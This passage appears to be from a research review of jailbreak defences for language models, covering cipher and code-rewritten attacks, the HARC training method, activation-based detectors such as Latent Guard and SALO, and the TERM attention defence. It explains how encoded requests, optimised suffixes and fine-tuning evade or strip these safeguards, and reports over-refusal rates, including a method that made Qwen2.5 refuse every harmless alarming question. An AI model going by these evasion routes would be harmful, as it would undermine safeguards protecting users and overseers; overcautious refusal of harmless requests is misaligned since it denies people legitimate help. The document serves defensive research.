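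These results fit with deliberative alignment better than their headlines suggest. Reasoning helps when the model has been trained or reminded to consider whether it should answer. A model that has learned only to solve problems uses the extra reasoning to work out an answer. In an extreme case, Yong and Bach's reasoning models were trained on harmless mathematics or programming, and then reasoned their way to answering requests they should have refused.

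None of Yang's four attacks used an encoding. When a request is in cipher, thinking also helps the model decode it. For example, a model without thinking might decode 30% of harmful requests and answer half of those, so the attack would succeed 15% of the time. If with thinking it decoded 95% and answered only a fifth of those, the attack would succeed 19% of the time, even though the model would refuse a much larger share of the requests it understood.

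Reasoning has not solved the problem for frontier models either. OpenAI's o4-mini, a later model in the same series as o1, decoded nearly all the harmful requests in most codes but still answered a minority of them. GPT-5 answered some harmful requests rewritten as mathematics. Models can decode a harmful request, recognise it and refuse, as the o1 example shows, but they do not always do so.

### Tying recognition to refusal

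If a model recognises harm internally and answers anyway, a developer could try to make the recognition trigger a refusal. HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues propose, trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together. For a harmful request, it minimises

$$L=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where each *p* is the cosine similarity between the model's activations and one of the two directions, and *m* is a minimum that both should reach. If *m* were 0.5, a request that scored 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal would have a loss of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss instead penalises any positive score. The training applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model recognises the harm only once it has begun to answer.

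HARC greatly reduced the success of attacks in ordinary language. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of persuasion fell from 65.5% to 1.0%. The success rate of CodeAttack, the only one of the four attacks that resembles an encoding, fell less, from 35.0% to 29.0% on the same model and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen2.5 7B. The reduction was larger on Llama 3.1 70B, from 68.8% to 24.2%. Adding preference training lowered CodeAttack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B to 6.0%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 7.4% to 19.5% on one of two tests.

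The weak result on code is more likely due to a gap in the training data than to the lack of a signal to amplify, which is Chua and colleagues' explanation. The harmful requests came from an existing collection, and the researchers did not rewrite them as code, so the training data probably contained no such prompts. Chua and colleagues argue that the loss has almost no effect on these prompts because their activations are nearly at right angles to both directions. But a cosine changes fastest when two directions are at right angles, so the loss would affect such prompts especially strongly if they were in the training data. They suggest including these prompts when computing the directions, which is sensible in either case, but the prompts probably need to be in the training set too.

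By itself, HARC did not increase over-refusal much. Llama's refusals of harmless but alarming questions fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, and its scores on school mathematics and programming barely changed. Those stable scores are weak evidence that harmless formal requests are safe from refusal, because ordinary exercises contain nothing that would make even an overcautious model refuse. After training with a rival method in the same comparison, Qwen2.5 refused every one of the harmless but alarming questions, yet it still scored 79.6% on mathematics, compared with 80.8% before. A harmless question written in the style of CodeAttack might trigger a refusal, but the study did not test this.

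Someone with access to the model's weights could also remove HARC using only about 160 harmful examples, so it is better suited to models that a company keeps on its own servers.

### Reading the signals instead

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use its activations to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. Across several types of jailbreak, it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. Further training that made a model accept harmful requests hardly changed this signal, so the detector could keep working after an attacker had removed the model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues also propose using it to reduce over-refusal, since it can show when a model is about to refuse a request that its activations represent as harmless.

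Llama Guard 3 blocked almost no requests written in cipher, so a detector that only matches it would offer little protection against encoded requests. A detector inside the model should do better only if the model decodes the request before replying. Even decoding may not be enough, because the harmfulness signal was also low for requests hidden in programs, which the models could clearly carry out.

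In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better place to read the refusal signal. They took pairs of questions that differed by a single harmful word, copied activations from the harmful question into the harmless one, and recorded whether the model then refused. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, at the token just after the harmful word. On Llama 3.2 3B, copying activations from there caused refusals at best more than 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the final token of the prompt.

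Their detector, SALO, therefore searches the whole prompt for a short burst of this activity. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, excluding known jailbreaks, and set it to flag 10% of harmless questions that sound alarming. On three open models, it caught 85% to 97% of requests that ended in a string of characters optimised to prevent refusal, and at least 98.8% of requests in automatically written disguises. When attackers also optimised the string to evade SALO, it still caught 84.3%, and the prompts often became too garbled to get a harmful answer.

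SALO resists strings added to the end of a prompt because a language model processes text in order, so the added text can't change the activations of a harmful word before it. Encoding a request removes this advantage by replacing the harmful word itself. Hu and colleagues accept that Base64 text may not trigger the detector if the model can't decode it, and they recommend decoding such text first. The same problem could arise if a model decodes a request only as it writes its reply, since the harmful word would never appear in the prompt.

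### A defence tested on ciphers

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does report results for ciphers separately. Its defence measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, on a scale from 0 for a single token to 1 for an even spread, and uses no harmfulness or refusal direction. If attention stays more diffuse during the reply than it was for the prompt, TERM weakens the changes that one layer makes to the activations, and reverses them if the difference persists. Without the reversal, the share of attacks that Llama 3.1 8B resisted, averaged over seven types, dropped from 97.0% to 41.7%.

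The next table shows the share of cipher attacks that each model resisted and its average refusal rate on two sets of harmless requests in ordinary language.

| Model | Ciphers resisted, before | Ciphers resisted, with TERM | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, with TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 99% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 97% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 100% | 13.7% | 6.8% |
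| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 98% | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 95% | 95% | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92% | 96% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

On the three older models, the improvement is close to the largest possible. Two rival defences that steer along fixed directions resisted none of the cipher attacks on Llama 3.1, though they resisted 46% to 100% of attacks of each other type. This is further evidence that directions found in plain text don't register enciphered harm. But another steering method, which adjusts to each input, resisted 82% of the cipher attacks, so steering can work against ciphers.

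The results before the defence was applied are surprising, however. Small open models have generally been poor at reading ciphers, yet every attack on three of them succeeded. Qwen3 0.6B, one of the weakest models in the study, resisted 95% of the attacks. It may have failed to understand most of them, and without decoding rates, the newer models' high scores are weak evidence about their safety training.

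TERM's low over-refusal does not show how it would treat a harmless request in cipher. Neither set of harmless requests tests encodings, and a crossword clue in ROT13 might scatter a model's attention as much as a harmful request does. Conversely, TERM might easily miss a harmful request rewritten as a mathematics problem. Dang and colleagues chose which layer to monitor by how well its attention separated harmful requests from school mathematics problems, and a request rewritten this way belongs to both groups.
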